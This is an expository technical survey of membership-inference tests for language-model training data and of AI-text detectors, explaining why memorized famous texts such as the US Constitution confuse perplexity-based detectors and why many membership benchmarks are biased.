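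When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that they had never inserted with excluded posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 percent of trials. Extra text led to this error, as in the calculation above, though here it was similar rather than identical. Testing more papers would not help, because the shift affects them all, so a fair comparison needs excluded texts of the same kind as the papers.

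### A second model as the denominator

Nobody can look up a text's probability in human writing, so a common substitute is the probability that a second language model, called a reference model, assigns to the text.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) explains why a second model is needed. The researchers generated 200,000 samples from the largest version of GPT-2 and inspected those with the lowest perplexity. They found the complete MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site. The model had memorized these, but such licences occur thousands of times in its training data, and the researchers wanted rare material such as personal details. They reasoned that a second model would also assign a high probability to common text, so they looked for samples that only the large GPT-2 predicted unusually well.

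This correction is designed to remove common passages from the results. If two developers train on the web, both models learn the MIT licence, and the ratio is close to 1 even though both corpora contain it thousands of times. A ratio near 1 is consistent with no single copy having made much difference, but it does not show that the licence was absent.

A high ratio can also mislead. If one developer's crawl includes a popular quotation site and the other's does not, the first model will predict those quotations better. The ratio then reflects a difference between the two corpora, but it does not show whether the cause is the publisher, the quotation site or another source.

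Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, describe the ideal reference model as one trained on the same kind of data as the target but on largely different documents. They consider this hard to achieve because developers usually collect whatever they can find on the web, so even datasets collected independently overlap. Most of the reference models they tried performed poorly, and combining them all did not help.

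Testers sometimes compare a model's predictions with those of a smaller model trained on the same data, expecting the smaller one to have memorized less. This works for rare text but not for the most common passages, since even very small models can reproduce software licences. The comparison can also make a test worse. When Koike and colleagues tested membership on GitHub code, plain loss had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.84, but dividing by the predictions of a 70-million-parameter model from the same family lowered it to between 0.37 and 0.44.

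Banaei and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference matters. The table gives the AUC for 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, with one document in each pair inserted once.

| Denominator | AUC |
|---|---|
| None (average log-likelihood alone) | 0.519 |
| Size after zlib compression | 0.517 |
| The same model just before the final stage of training | 0.603 |
| A model retrained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 |
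| The exact twin | 0.767 |

The earlier version of the model is a weak reference because it was not trained on any of the final stage's data. The retrained model is nearly as good as the twin, but building one requires the developer's exact data mixture, which outsiders rarely have. Even with the twin, a single threshold for all documents detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Training on a document once raised the probability of its average token by about 2 percent, and individual documents' scores varied by more than that for other reasons.

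Using many reference models instead of one also has limits. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of large samples from C4. Some models had trained on a given text and others had not, so the researchers could compare the target model's loss on it with the losses of both groups. With 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained in a single pass on a standard amount of data. For one small model, it rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers halved the dataset and trained on it twice, which agrees with the caveat about single-pass training.

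Training models on random halves of the data does not solve the problem of common text, because a model that misses one copy of a text still trains on many of the others, as in the counterfactual memorization experiment.

The exact twin is a better reference here because it was trained on the same other copies as the target. That removes the uncertainty about how many copies there would have been otherwise, which makes an added copy undetectable in the calculation above. Banaei and colleagues inserted some Wikipedia pages that the model had already been trained on in both stages of its training. One more exposure to these pages was easier to detect (AUC 0.957) than a first exposure to new text.

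This result and another from the same experiment both limit the counting model from the previous section, in which the first copy has the largest effect. The effect of inserting a paper grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.726 for 32. The growth has to level off eventually, and may already have done so for passages with thousands of copies, which the experiment did not test.

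### Compression, altered copies and word counts

Other methods estimate the denominator without a second language model. Each corrects for some kind of predictability, but none measures how often a whole passage occurs in the training data.

The option that takes the least compute is zlib, a widely used compression program. It replaces strings repeated within a text with short references to their earlier occurrence and gives frequent characters shorter codes. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* divides the logarithm of the model's perplexity by the compressed size of the text. This filters out output such as "I love you" repeated fifty times, which is easy to predict and compresses to a very small size.

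However, zlib compresses each text without using other documents, so it compresses a famous licence about as well as an unknown contract in similar language. A language model predicts the licence far better, so common passages stand out strongly under this score. When the researchers ranked GPT-2's samples this way, they mostly found news headlines, licences and repeated forum text. Only one find was a string of random characters or similar, compared with 13 and 10 when they used the two smaller versions of GPT-2 as references instead. In their best setting, 67 percent of the samples that zlib selected were memorized. The score is therefore a useful sign that a text was in the training data, but it is very little help in identifying which copy the model learned from.

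Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, compare a text with slightly altered versions of itself. A second program suggests replacements for single words, which gives about 100 "neighbours" $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$. The score is the text's loss minus the average loss of its neighbours:

$$L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i)$$

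The method assumes that the neighbours are about as likely as the original in ordinary writing and that the model has not trained on them. If so, a much lower loss on the original suggests that the model trained on it. In a test on a GPT-2 model further trained on news summaries, the method identified 8.3 percent of the training texts at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Tests that used a reference model instead identified just under 5 percent when that model was trained on similar news from elsewhere, and 18.9 percent when it was trained on other summaries from the same collection.

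The first assumption is false for a famous sentence. "It is a truth universally acknowledged" is far more common in human writing than "It is a fact universally acknowledged", because people quote Austen. A model that learned the line from any of its copies will assign a much higher probability to the original wording, and anyone relying on the test will attribute this to whichever copy is in dispute.

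Templated texts, such as the flight advertisements in C4, break the second assumption. Replacing one city with another may produce an advertisement that is also in the training data. The model then predicts the original and its neighbours equally well, so the test can miss a text that was in the training data.

DC-PDD, a method from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models*, corrects for common words. It estimates how often each token occurs by counting tokens in about 15 gigabytes of C4 or a similar corpus. Each token in the text then gets the score

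$$\alpha_i = -P_M(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \cdot \log f(x_i)$$

where *f* is the token's frequency in that corpus. The method caps each score, averages over the first occurrence of every distinct token, and compares the average with a threshold. It counts a confident prediction of a rare word as stronger evidence than a confident prediction of "the". On a set of book passages, this raised the AUC for GPT-3 from 0.639, for an earlier method that uses only the least probable tokens, to 0.725.

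Single-token frequencies contain no information about word order, so a sentence that occurs once gets the same correction as one that occurs 10,000 times if they use the same words. The correction works especially badly for fixed phrases with rare words. The word "merchantability" is rare in general but almost certain to appear at one point in the MIT licence. If a token makes up one in 10,000 of the corpus and the model gives it a probability of 0.99, it scores 9.1. With the same probability, "the" scores only 3.0 if it makes up 5 percent of the corpus. A licence full of words like "merchantability" therefore looks like strong evidence of membership, no matter which of its thousands of copies is being tested.

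A more recent method, described in Sun and Cai's *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026), has a related limitation. One of its measurements is each token's probability with context divided by its probability without context. This removes some of the effect of common words but leaves in the effect of common phrases, because a model that has seen a phrase thousands of times predicts each word in it much better with context than without it.

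### Whether the methods work for both questions

If detection and membership tests both approximate the same ratio, a method that is good at one should tend to be good at the other. Koike and colleagues tested this with seven membership methods, five detectors and several simple scores such as plain loss. The membership trials used five kinds of text from the Pile and five models trained on it. The detection trials used eight kinds of writing and three text generators.

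The methods' rankings on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean identical order. Among the ten best membership methods, the correlation was 0.78. Binoculars, a detector that divides a text's perplexity by a figure computed from two models' predictions, had the best average on both tasks.

The correlation supports the idea of a shared target, but it could also arise because the methods are so similar. All of them work from the same kind of token probabilities, and some are nearly identical. The neighbour method for membership and a detector called DetectGPT use essentially the same formula, so their rankings would agree whether or not the two tasks share a target. The correlation also reflects only how the methods rank, not how accurate they are. For the largest model in the membership trials, plain loss had an average AUC of 0.551, close to guessing, but it often exceeded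 0.95 in the detection trials.

Repeated text may also have helped Binoculars in the membership trials. Its second model there was trained on a deduplicated version of the first model's corpus, so many passages appeared more often in the first model's training data. A ratio between two such models could reflect the number of copies as well as membership. Koike and colleagues did not test this possibility.

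The zlib-based score was an exception to the general pattern, ranking tenth of 15 on membership and fourteenth on detection. In the membership trials, people had written both groups of texts, and the two groups compressed about equally well. Machine-written text is easier to compress than human writing, so in the detection trials it had both a lower loss and a smaller compressed size. Dividing one by the other removed most of the difference between machine and human text.

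## Detecting machine-written text

In April 2023 a Twitter user shared a screenshot in which well-known AI detectors labelled the 1787 US Constitution as machine-written, as Basheer reported in *AI-Detector Flags US Constitution as AI-Generated* (2023). The Constitution is one of the most widely copied texts in English, and several early detectors relied on perplexity, which tends to be low for text that appears often in a model's training data.

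Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, describes the same error with the Declaration of Independence. Textbooks and websites reproduce the Declaration verbatim, so models learn to predict nearly every token. When Emi scored it with GPT-2, perplexity was low throughout and lowest in the first sentence, which people quote most. Models usually predict the opening of a text worst because they have little preceding text to go on. The pattern therefore suggests that memorization explains the low perplexity more than eighteenth-century style does.

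Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the perplexity varies over a document. People tend to mix predictable phrases with surprising ones, while machine-written text is more even. Burstiness doesn't help with the Declaration, because a text that a model predicts well from beginning to end also has low burstiness. The article illustrates the problem but doesn't give error rates. Emi works for Pangram, which sells a different kind of detector.

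### How Binoculars works

In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) tested famous texts more systematically. They had designed their detector, Binoculars, to fix another weakness of perplexity, its dependence on the prompt. When they asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer had a high perplexity because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together. A perplexity-based detector without the prompt would mistake such a text for human writing.

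Binoculars corrects for this by estimating how predictable a model's own writing would be at the same points in the text. It uses two versions of the open model Falcon, a base version and one trained further to follow instructions.

1. The instruction-trained version scores the text in the usual way. Its average loss per token is the logarithm of the perplexity.
2. At each position, the base version assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Binoculars calculates the loss that the instruction-trained version would have on average if someone drew the next token from those probabilities. The mean over all positions is the logarithm of the cross-perplexity.
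3. Binoculars divides the result of step 1 by the result of step 2.

Writing $P_I$ for the instruction-trained version, $P_F$ for the base version and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before position *i*, the score is

$$B(x) = \frac{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\log P_I(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{v} P_F(v \mid x_{<i})\,\log P_I(v \mid x_{<i})}$$

where *v* runs over the vocabulary. Human text scores about 1 on average. Binoculars labels a text as machine-written if its score is below 0.901, a threshold that Hans and colleagues chose to maximize accuracy on collections of news, essays, stories and medical papers. The capybara text scores 0.73, so Binoculars classifies it correctly.

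The division does not solve the problem of famous texts, even though both versions of Falcon predict the Constitution easily. Suppose that at every position both versions give one token a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. The expected loss is then 0.555 nats. If the most likely token appears 90 percent of the time, as the probabilities imply, the actual loss is also 0.555 and the score is 1. If it appears every time, as it might in a memorized passage, the actual loss is only 0.105 and the score falls to 0.19.

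The score is therefore low when a text matches the models' top predictions more often than their probabilities imply. Chatbot output tends to score low because chatbots favour likely tokens, but a memorized text can also score low, whoever wrote it.

### Eleven famous texts

Hans and colleagues scored 11 texts they thought models had likely memorized. The table shows seven, and the other four scored between 0.949 and 0.989.

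| Text | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.668 | 0.879 | 0.760 | machine |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.000 | 1.234 | 0.810 | machine |
| Passage from the series *Cosmos* | 2.391 | 2.828 | 0.845 | machine |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" (Bob Dylan) | 1.117 | 1.219 | 0.917 | human |
| Passage from a Harry Potter book | 2.594 | 2.688 | 0.965 | human |
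| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.719 | 2.750 | 0.989 | human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" (Dylan, unreleased) | 3.297 | 3.266 | 1.010 | human |

Three of the 11 fall on the machine side. Memorization is a good explanation for the Constitution and the speech, whose perplexities are only about 2 and 2.7. It is a weaker explanation for the *Cosmos* passage, whose perplexity of about 11 is not far below the Harry Potter passage's 13. The *Cosmos* passage scores low mainly because its cross-perplexity is high.

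"Blowin' in the Wind" is almost as easy to predict as the speech, yet Binoculars classifies it as human. The song is only 0.016 above the threshold, although Hans and colleagues call the verdict confident. The chapter from *A Tale of Two Cities* is no easier to predict than much ordinary prose, perhaps because people quote its opening sentence far more often than the pages that follow.

Three errors in 11 texts is a rate of 27 percent, but with so few texts the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 61 percent. The researchers also picked the texts by hand. The test shows that the error happens but provides little evidence of how often it happens with famous texts.

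### When the flag is defensible

Hans and colleagues argue that these results are consistent with what Binoculars measures, which is how likely a similar language model is to produce a text. A model is likely to generate the Constitution even though a person wrote it.

The best test of whether a model wrote a text, as the previous section explained, divides the text's probability under the model by its probability in human writing. People reproduce the Constitution very often, so a model's ability to recite it is weak evidence that a given copy came from a model.

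Hans and colleagues suggest that flagging memorized text as machine-written may be acceptable or even useful for finding plagiarism. Whether this defence works depends on how people use the flag. A student who submits a famous speech as original work has copied it, whether from a book or a chatbot, and the flag prompts a teacher to check. The teacher would still be wrong to conclude from the flag that the student used a chatbot.

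The defence fails when a flag needs to show that no person wrote the text. Hans and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to remove machine-written text from a training corpus. A filter based on Binoculars could also delete some of the most widely read human writing.

Binoculars is less likely than plain perplexity to flag an essay as machine-written merely because it quotes a famous text. For example, an essay's own prose might have an average loss of 3 nats and a Binoculars score of 1. If quotations with the Constitution's values from the table make up half of the essay's tokens, its perplexity falls from about 20 to about 6, but its Binoculars score falls only to 0.95. The quotations would have to make up about 71 percent of the tokens to push the score below the threshold, because they add little to the score's numerator or denominator.

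### Predictable text that few people quote

Human writing can be predictable without being famous. Patent claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent protects, are an example. European law requires them to be clear and concise, and Banerjee (2026) argues in *The Perplexity Trap* that this pushes human drafters towards the same even, predictable wording that language models produce.

Banerjee compared 500 granted European telecommunications patents with 500 machine-written counterparts. Binoculars wrongly flagged 78.3 percent of the human-written claims as machine-written, DetectGPT 80.5 percent, and Fast-DetectGPT, a faster variant of DetectGPT, 61.3 percent. These tests used scoring models small enough to fit on consumer hardware, but the problem persisted with the larger models that the detectors' designers had used. In patents on pharmaceuticals, organic chemistry and wind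 turbines, the average false-positive rate was 84.6 percent.

People rarely quote telecommunications patents, so fame cannot explain these errors. Repetition may contribute, because drafters reuse stock phrases and patent offices often publish several versions of the same document. Banerjee also tried a classifier that uses seven measures of linguistic complexity and no token probabilities. It was 74.0 percent accurate overall but still flagged 28.1 percent of the human texts, so formulaic human writing evidently resembles machine writing in more than its perplexity.

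A limited vocabulary can have a similar effect. *Who Wrote This?* (2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, discusses a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English-test essays by non-native speakers. The essays that all seven flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the others. After a rewrite that raised the essays' perplexity, the average false-positive rate fell sharply. Copies in training data are an unlikely cause, since few websites reproduce exam essays.

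Detectors based on perplexity do not always make this error. Hans and colleagues ran Binoculars on essays from a website for English learners, and it classified 99.67 percent of them correctly.

The choice of threshold can also produce false positives. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing from 2018 to 2022. Three simple scores based on token probabilities flagged 99.8 to 100 percent of the human-written documents as machine-written, while some other detectors flagged less than 1 percent of them. A rate near 100 percent suggests that the threshold does not suit academic prose. Memorization is a poor explanation because it would have to affect almost every document.

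### Wikipedia and formal style

Results on encyclopedia articles are harder to interpret, because the articles are both formal and heavily represented in training data. Emi attributes detectors' errors on Wikipedia to repeated training. However, *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (Morloher, Reschke and Mady, 2026) reports a high error rate for a detector that does not calculate perplexity.

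Morloher and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a text is machine-written. They started with RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into numerical features, and trained it further on labelled human and machine-written texts. The classifier flagged 339 of 2,000 human-written Wikipedia introductions (16.95 percent) but only one of 1,199 human-written news articles (0.08 percent).

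These figures cannot show that memorization caused the errors. The researchers suggest that the classifier associates a formal, factual tone with machines. They expected the flagged introductions to have low perplexity and burstiness, but did not measure either. Their direct evidence is an analysis of which words pushed individual articles towards the machine label. In one article those words included "John", "original" and "an", which is weak support for any general explanation.

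Another possible explanation is that the classifier was trained on too few examples of formal human writing. Its human examples included Reddit posts, web text and answers to questions. The choice of training data greatly affects the results. When Morloher and colleagues trained the same kind of model on a different collection, one of questions and answers, it flagged 520 of the 1,199 news articles.

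The threshold also makes the contrast between news and Wikipedia look larger. On news, the classifier labelled so much text as human that it missed 52 percent of the machine-written articles. Its AUC was 0.995 on news and 0.908 on Wikipedia, so it did separate the two classes less well on Wikipedia. But different models wrote the machine texts in the two trials, so the AUCs are hard to compare. This doesn't affect the false-positive rates, which depend only on the human texts.

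A classifier can also learn to rely on predictability without calculating it. *MAGE* (2023), a study of detection across many kinds of text, found that the human texts a trained Longformer classifier wrongly flagged had significantly lower perplexity than those it classified correctly. The same could be true of the Wikipedia introductions, and comparing the perplexity of the 339 flagged ones with that of the other 1,661 would be a simple test.

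### When the scoring model has trained on both kinds of text

If training on a text always made it look machine-written, a detector would fail on any human text that its scoring model had trained on. Nassif and Cooper tested their detector, *Telescope*, on such texts and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Telescope measures the probability that the scoring model assigns to each token being immediately repeated. This probability tends to be lower in machine-written text. They suggest that models acquire a bias about repetition early in training and never lose it.

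SmolLM-360M is a small open model whose training data included both human-written web pages from FineWeb and machine-written texts from Cosmopedia V2. Detection scores computed with the model still separated the two, with an AUC of 0.996 for Telescope, 0.952 for plain perplexity and 0.769 for Binoculars.

Being in the training data therefore does not by itself make human pages look machine-written. This agrees with the finding, described earlier, that a single exposure barely changes a model's loss. The result is weak evidence about the Constitution, because most web pages have few copies compared with a famous document. Genre may also explain part of the separation, since many Cosmopedia texts imitate textbooks and most web pages do not. Nassif and Cooper list poetry and other formulaic writing among Telescope's weak points.

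### Training a classifier on its own errors

A perplexity score reduces a text to one number, so it cannot distinguish a famous speech from a chatbot's essay with the same perplexity. A trained classifier works from the words themselves and can learn to tell them apart if its training data contains suitable examples.

Developers can use hard-negative mining to find human writing that a classifier mistakes for machine-written text. They train a classifier, run it on a large collection of human writing, add the texts it wrongly flags to the training data with the label "human", retrain it, and repeat. If the collection includes old laws, speeches and encyclopedia articles, the classifier can learn that such writing often comes from people.

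Pangram says this process lowers its false-positive rate towards zero. Emi reports that the rate fell from 2 percent to 0.01 percent as the company trained its classifier on more human text. GPTZero, a competitor, says it trains its model on millions of documents and tests it partly on difficult articles unlike those in its training data. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

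Independent tests support the claim of low error rates on ordinary human writing. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested three commercial detectors in the versions available in June 2026. The human sample was 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 well-known authors and published before 2022. Three language models wrote the comparison passages, 297 from short prompts and 297 in imitation of the human authors.

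| Share wrongly classified | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
| Machine passages, short prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Machine passages, imitating an author | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction, about 10 percent of the fiction passages. Originality.ai is also a trained classifier, so training alone does not guarantee a low error rate. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero says it relies on perplexity and burstiness, and it made no errors on the human passages. A trained model can use perplexity as one input among several, which may be how GPTZero avoids the errors of a plain perplexity threshold.

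Zero errors in 495 passages would normally put the true error rate below about 0.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The evidence is somewhat weaker here because each author contributed five passages. A blog post by a well-known author is also not necessarily well known itself. Epoch AI did not select texts for how often other people had copied them, so its result does not settle whether these detectors handle heavily represented text correctly.

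Other recent tests have a similar limit. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 200 human texts from a public benchmark. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found low false-positive rates for both detectors' "AI" labels on university application essays written before ChatGPT. These essays are a good check on ordinary student writing, but few copies of them exist online.

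Researchers use old texts in tests of AI detectors because they can be confident that people wrote them. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that the detectors made no errors on research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but that Pangram flagged 14.9 percent of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9 percent. Nobody knows how many of the recent flags are errors, since some researchers may have used chatbots to write their abstracts.

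Old texts have had years to enter training data, so testing detectors on them can mislead. A detector based on perplexity can look worse than it would on new human writing, while a trained classifier can look better if its developers used the same texts as human examples.

A newer approach is to ask a general-purpose model directly who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports false-positive rates near zero for leading models on 9,687 human documents. A model that recognizes the Constitution could in principle identify its source, so the same memorization that distorts a perplexity score would become evidence of human authorship.

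### Separating fame from style

A direct test would compare famous passages with obscure ones of the same period and style. The US Constitution could be paired with little-quoted state constitutions and statutes from the 1780s, and a famous speech with less familiar speeches by the same person. Researchers could count the copies of each passage in an open training corpus, then score the passages with a model trained on that corpus. If a detector flags both groups about equally often, style is the likely cause. If it flags mainly the famous passages, the cause is the number of copies in the corpus or some other trait they share.

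The two Dylan songs in the table form one such pair. The famous song has a perplexity of about 3 and a Binoculars score of 0.917, while the unreleased one has a perplexity of about 27 and a score of 1.010. Copying would produce a difference in this direction, but a single pair could differ for many reasons. Researchers would need about 100 passages in each group to distinguish reliably between false-positive rates of 1 and 10 percent.

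Famous passages may share traits besides repetition in the training data that affect the detector's results. Researchers could rule these out by training one set of models on many copies of randomly chosen obscure passages and an otherwise identical set without them, then running the detector on those passages with each set.

| Human passages | Models trained without them | Models trained on many copies |
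|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modern prose | baseline error rate | effect of copies |
| Formal or archaic prose | effect of style | effect of both |

The difference between the columns would measure the effect of copies, and the difference between the rows the effect of style. The last cell would also show whether copies do more harm when the prose is already predictable. Wei and colleagues' Hubble models would be a good starting point because they already come in such pairs. Binoculars would need two models with the same tokenizer, each in both versions.

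Results from commercial classifiers need a different interpretation because a company may have added the Constitution to its examples of human writing after the publicity in 2023. If it did, a correct verdict on the Constitution is little evidence of how the classifier handles similar prose. The obscure statutes would be a harder test, and a classifier might label them machine-written even if it labels the Constitution human-written.

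## Inferring whether a text was in the training data

Membership tests are used to determine whether a model was trained on a text, regardless of who wrote it. Researchers usually call these tests attacks because they first developed them to study privacy leaks. In fair comparisons on large models, most do little better than guessing. Many of the higher published scores come from comparing texts in the training data with a different kind of text outside it, often with less common wording.

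### The membership game

Researchers evaluate a membership test by playing a game many times. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, describe each round in two steps.

1. The researchers flip a fair coin. On heads they draw a text at random from the training data, and on tails they draw one that the model has not trained on.
2. The test receives the text and some access to the model, and returns a score.

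If the members and non-members come from the same distribution, a test can beat guessing only by getting information from the model. If the distributions differ, a test may not need the model at all. For example, if someone put the words "The quick, brown fox jumps" in front of every training text, a test could be right almost every time by looking for those words, even if the model had learned nothing.

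Common wording can reveal membership in the same way, though less obviously. If the non-members contain fewer quotations, licence notices and stock phrases than the members, a test can score well by measuring how common a text's wording is.

### Five tests on the Pythia models

Duan and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven sources and cut every text to at most 200 words. The non-members came from the Pile's held-out test set. Duan and colleagues released their texts and code as a benchmark called MIMIR, which other researchers have since reused.

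They compared five scores. Four were plain loss, loss relative to a second model, loss divided by compressed size, and loss relative to altered versions of the text. The fifth, Min-k%, averages the loss over only the 20 percent of tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. It is based on the assumption that an unfamiliar text will contain more tokens to which the model assigns very low probability.

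No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any source except GitHub, even against the largest, 12-billion-parameter model. Against that model, plain loss scored 0.678 on GitHub code, but its scores on the other sources ranged from 0.485 on mathematics problems to 0.527 on arXiv papers.

One of the two reasons Duan and colleagues give for the weak results is that a single pass over a very large dataset leaves little trace of each text. When they tested another set of models, trained for 1 to 14 passes over samples of C4, the AUC rose roughly in proportion to the number of passes.

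The second reason is that non-members share much of their wording with the training data. Duan and colleagues measured this as 7-gram overlap, the share of a text's seven-word sequences that also occur in the training data. The average was 32.5 percent for non-members from Wikipedia and 76.9 percent for those from GitHub. The model has therefore trained on large parts of these texts, although the game counts them as non-members.

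### Keeping only unusual non-members

To test whether overlap made the game harder, Duan and colleagues repeated it using only non-members with at most 20 percent overlap. The table shows the AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model before and after this change.

| Source | Average overlap before | Loss, all non-members | Loss, low overlap only | Reference model, all non-members | Reference model, low overlap only |
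|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.516 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.677 |
| arXiv | 39.3% | 0.527 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.715 |
| PubMed Central | 41.0% | 0.506 | 0.780 | 0.559 | 0.595 |
| GitHub | 76.9% | 0.678 | 0.878 | 0.559 | 0.615 |

The scores rose everywhere, which supports the idea that overlap hides the difference between members and non-members. But the filter left only non-members that were unusually original, while the members still had their usual share of stock phrases. A model trained on everything in the Pile except these 1,000 members would probably still predict them better than the low-overlap non-members, because the members' wording is more typical of the source. A test could therefore achieve a high AUC without detecting any effect of training on the members.

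The reference-model results support this interpretation. On PubMed Central, the AUC rose by 0.274 for plain loss but by only 0.036 for the reference test. Duan and colleagues suggest that the reference model also predicts the unusual texts poorly, so subtracting its loss cancels much of the difference. They warn other researchers against filtering benchmarks this way.

A similar filter explains why GitHub had the highest score in the original game, despite its overlap. For every benchmark, Duan and colleagues removed non-members that shared more than 80 percent of their 13-word runs with the training data. Code repeats copyright notices, function definitions and web-page tags so often that only a small share of GitHub's non-members passed. Those that did were probably outliers, which a model predicts badly whether or not it trained on the members. The score of 0.678 is therefore poor evidence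 that membership is easier to detect in code.

Filtering only the non-members removes repeated text from one side of the comparison. Suppose a developer holds out 1 percent of a corpus at random, and a researcher then deletes every held-out document that has a duplicate in the training data. A held-out document with one duplicate is kept only if the duplicate was also held out, and there is about a 1 percent chance of that. Repeated documents therefore almost disappear from the non-members but remain among the members. Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole corpus before splitting it, which only the developer can do.

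Another solution is possible for open models whose developers publish intermediate versions and the order of the training data. If the order is random, the texts just before and after a given point in training come from the same distribution. A researcher can test the version of the model from that point, treating the earlier texts as members of the training data and the later ones as non-members. Wang and colleagues did this with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Six tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above 0.5. These are averages over the whole Pile, so a test could still work on some kinds of text.

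### Newer articles as non-members

For most models, outsiders have neither the training data nor a held-out set. Many researchers have therefore used texts written after the training data ends as non-members, since the model cannot have trained on them. When Duan and colleagues replaced their Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC of the reference test on the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model and the members' source were the same.

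The newer articles had an average overlap of only 13.9 percent, so this is again partly an effect of the low-overlap filter. But overlap cannot explain everything, because the AUC rose from 0.723 with arXiv papers from August 2020 as non-members to 0.795 with papers from June 2023, while the overlap fell only from 22.7 to 20.5 percent. New research topics, terms and dates probably account for much of the difference.

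*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed how easily such clues can produce a high score. Its "blind" tests use only the text and never query the model. One predicts "member" if all the dates mentioned in a text fall before a cutoff. Another is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and learns from labelled examples which words are more common in members than in non-members.

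On WikiMIA, a popular benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023, the best published test identified 43.2 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The date test identified 52.3 percent and the bag-of-words test 94.7 percent. Blind tests also beat the best published results on seven other benchmarks for text and image models. They won only narrowly on Duan and colleagues' newer Wikipedia articles, where the blind test had an AUC of 0.799 and the best published test 0.796.

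Choosing non-members from just after the cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One benchmark compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference with a deadline that month. A blind test still did slightly better than the best published test, though both identified fewer than 3 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

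If a blind test scores well on a benchmark, other tests could score as well without using any information from the model. We therefore can't tell from the benchmark whether they use such information, though they may.

### A threshold from the wrong texts

Choosing unsuitable non-members also distorts the threshold, which does the most harm when the text being tested is common. Suppose a tester calibrates a membership test on ordinary web pages that the model has not trained on. Their scores are normally distributed, with higher scores indicating membership, and the tester sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a false-positive rate of 1 percent for such pages.

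Now suppose the tester applies this threshold to new pages made up mostly of licences, famous quotations and other common text. The model has not trained on these pages either, but it predicts their wording well, so their scores average 1.5 standard deviations higher. The threshold is only 0.83 standard deviations above their mean, so the test flags about 20 percent of them.

The table adds ordinary members, whose scores average 0.1 standard deviations above those of ordinary non-members. That gives an AUC of 0.53, close to what Duan and colleagues found for plain loss on arXiv. All three groups have the same spread.

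| Group of 1,000 texts | Average score, in standard deviations | Texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary non-members | 0 | 10 |
| Ordinary members | 0.1 | 13 |
| Non-members with common text | 1.5 | 204 |

Only 13 of the 227 flagged texts are members. The tester could raise the threshold until it flags 1 percent of the non-members with common text, but the test would then catch only about one in 10,000 ordinary members. A separate threshold for common text would be better, but the tester would need to find comparable pages that the model had not trained on.

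Duan and colleagues measured an error of this kind. They set a threshold for plain loss that flagged 1 percent of the newer Wikipedia articles. The same threshold flagged 9.8 percent of the original non-members from the Pile. If the scores were normally distributed, that difference would correspond to a shift of about one standard deviation, so the 1.5 in the example is not extreme.

### Members with a few words changed

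In the game, a text is a member only if the model trained on that exact text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target", because non-members can overlap heavily with the training data and a lightly edited member no longer matches the training text exactly.

Duan and colleagues replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens in each member text with random tokens, then tested the results at thresholds that flagged 1, 5 or 10 percent of real non-members. Plain loss flagged none of the edited texts at any threshold, even when only one token had changed. This is surprising, because a single odd token should add less than a tenth of a nat to the average loss of a 200-word text.

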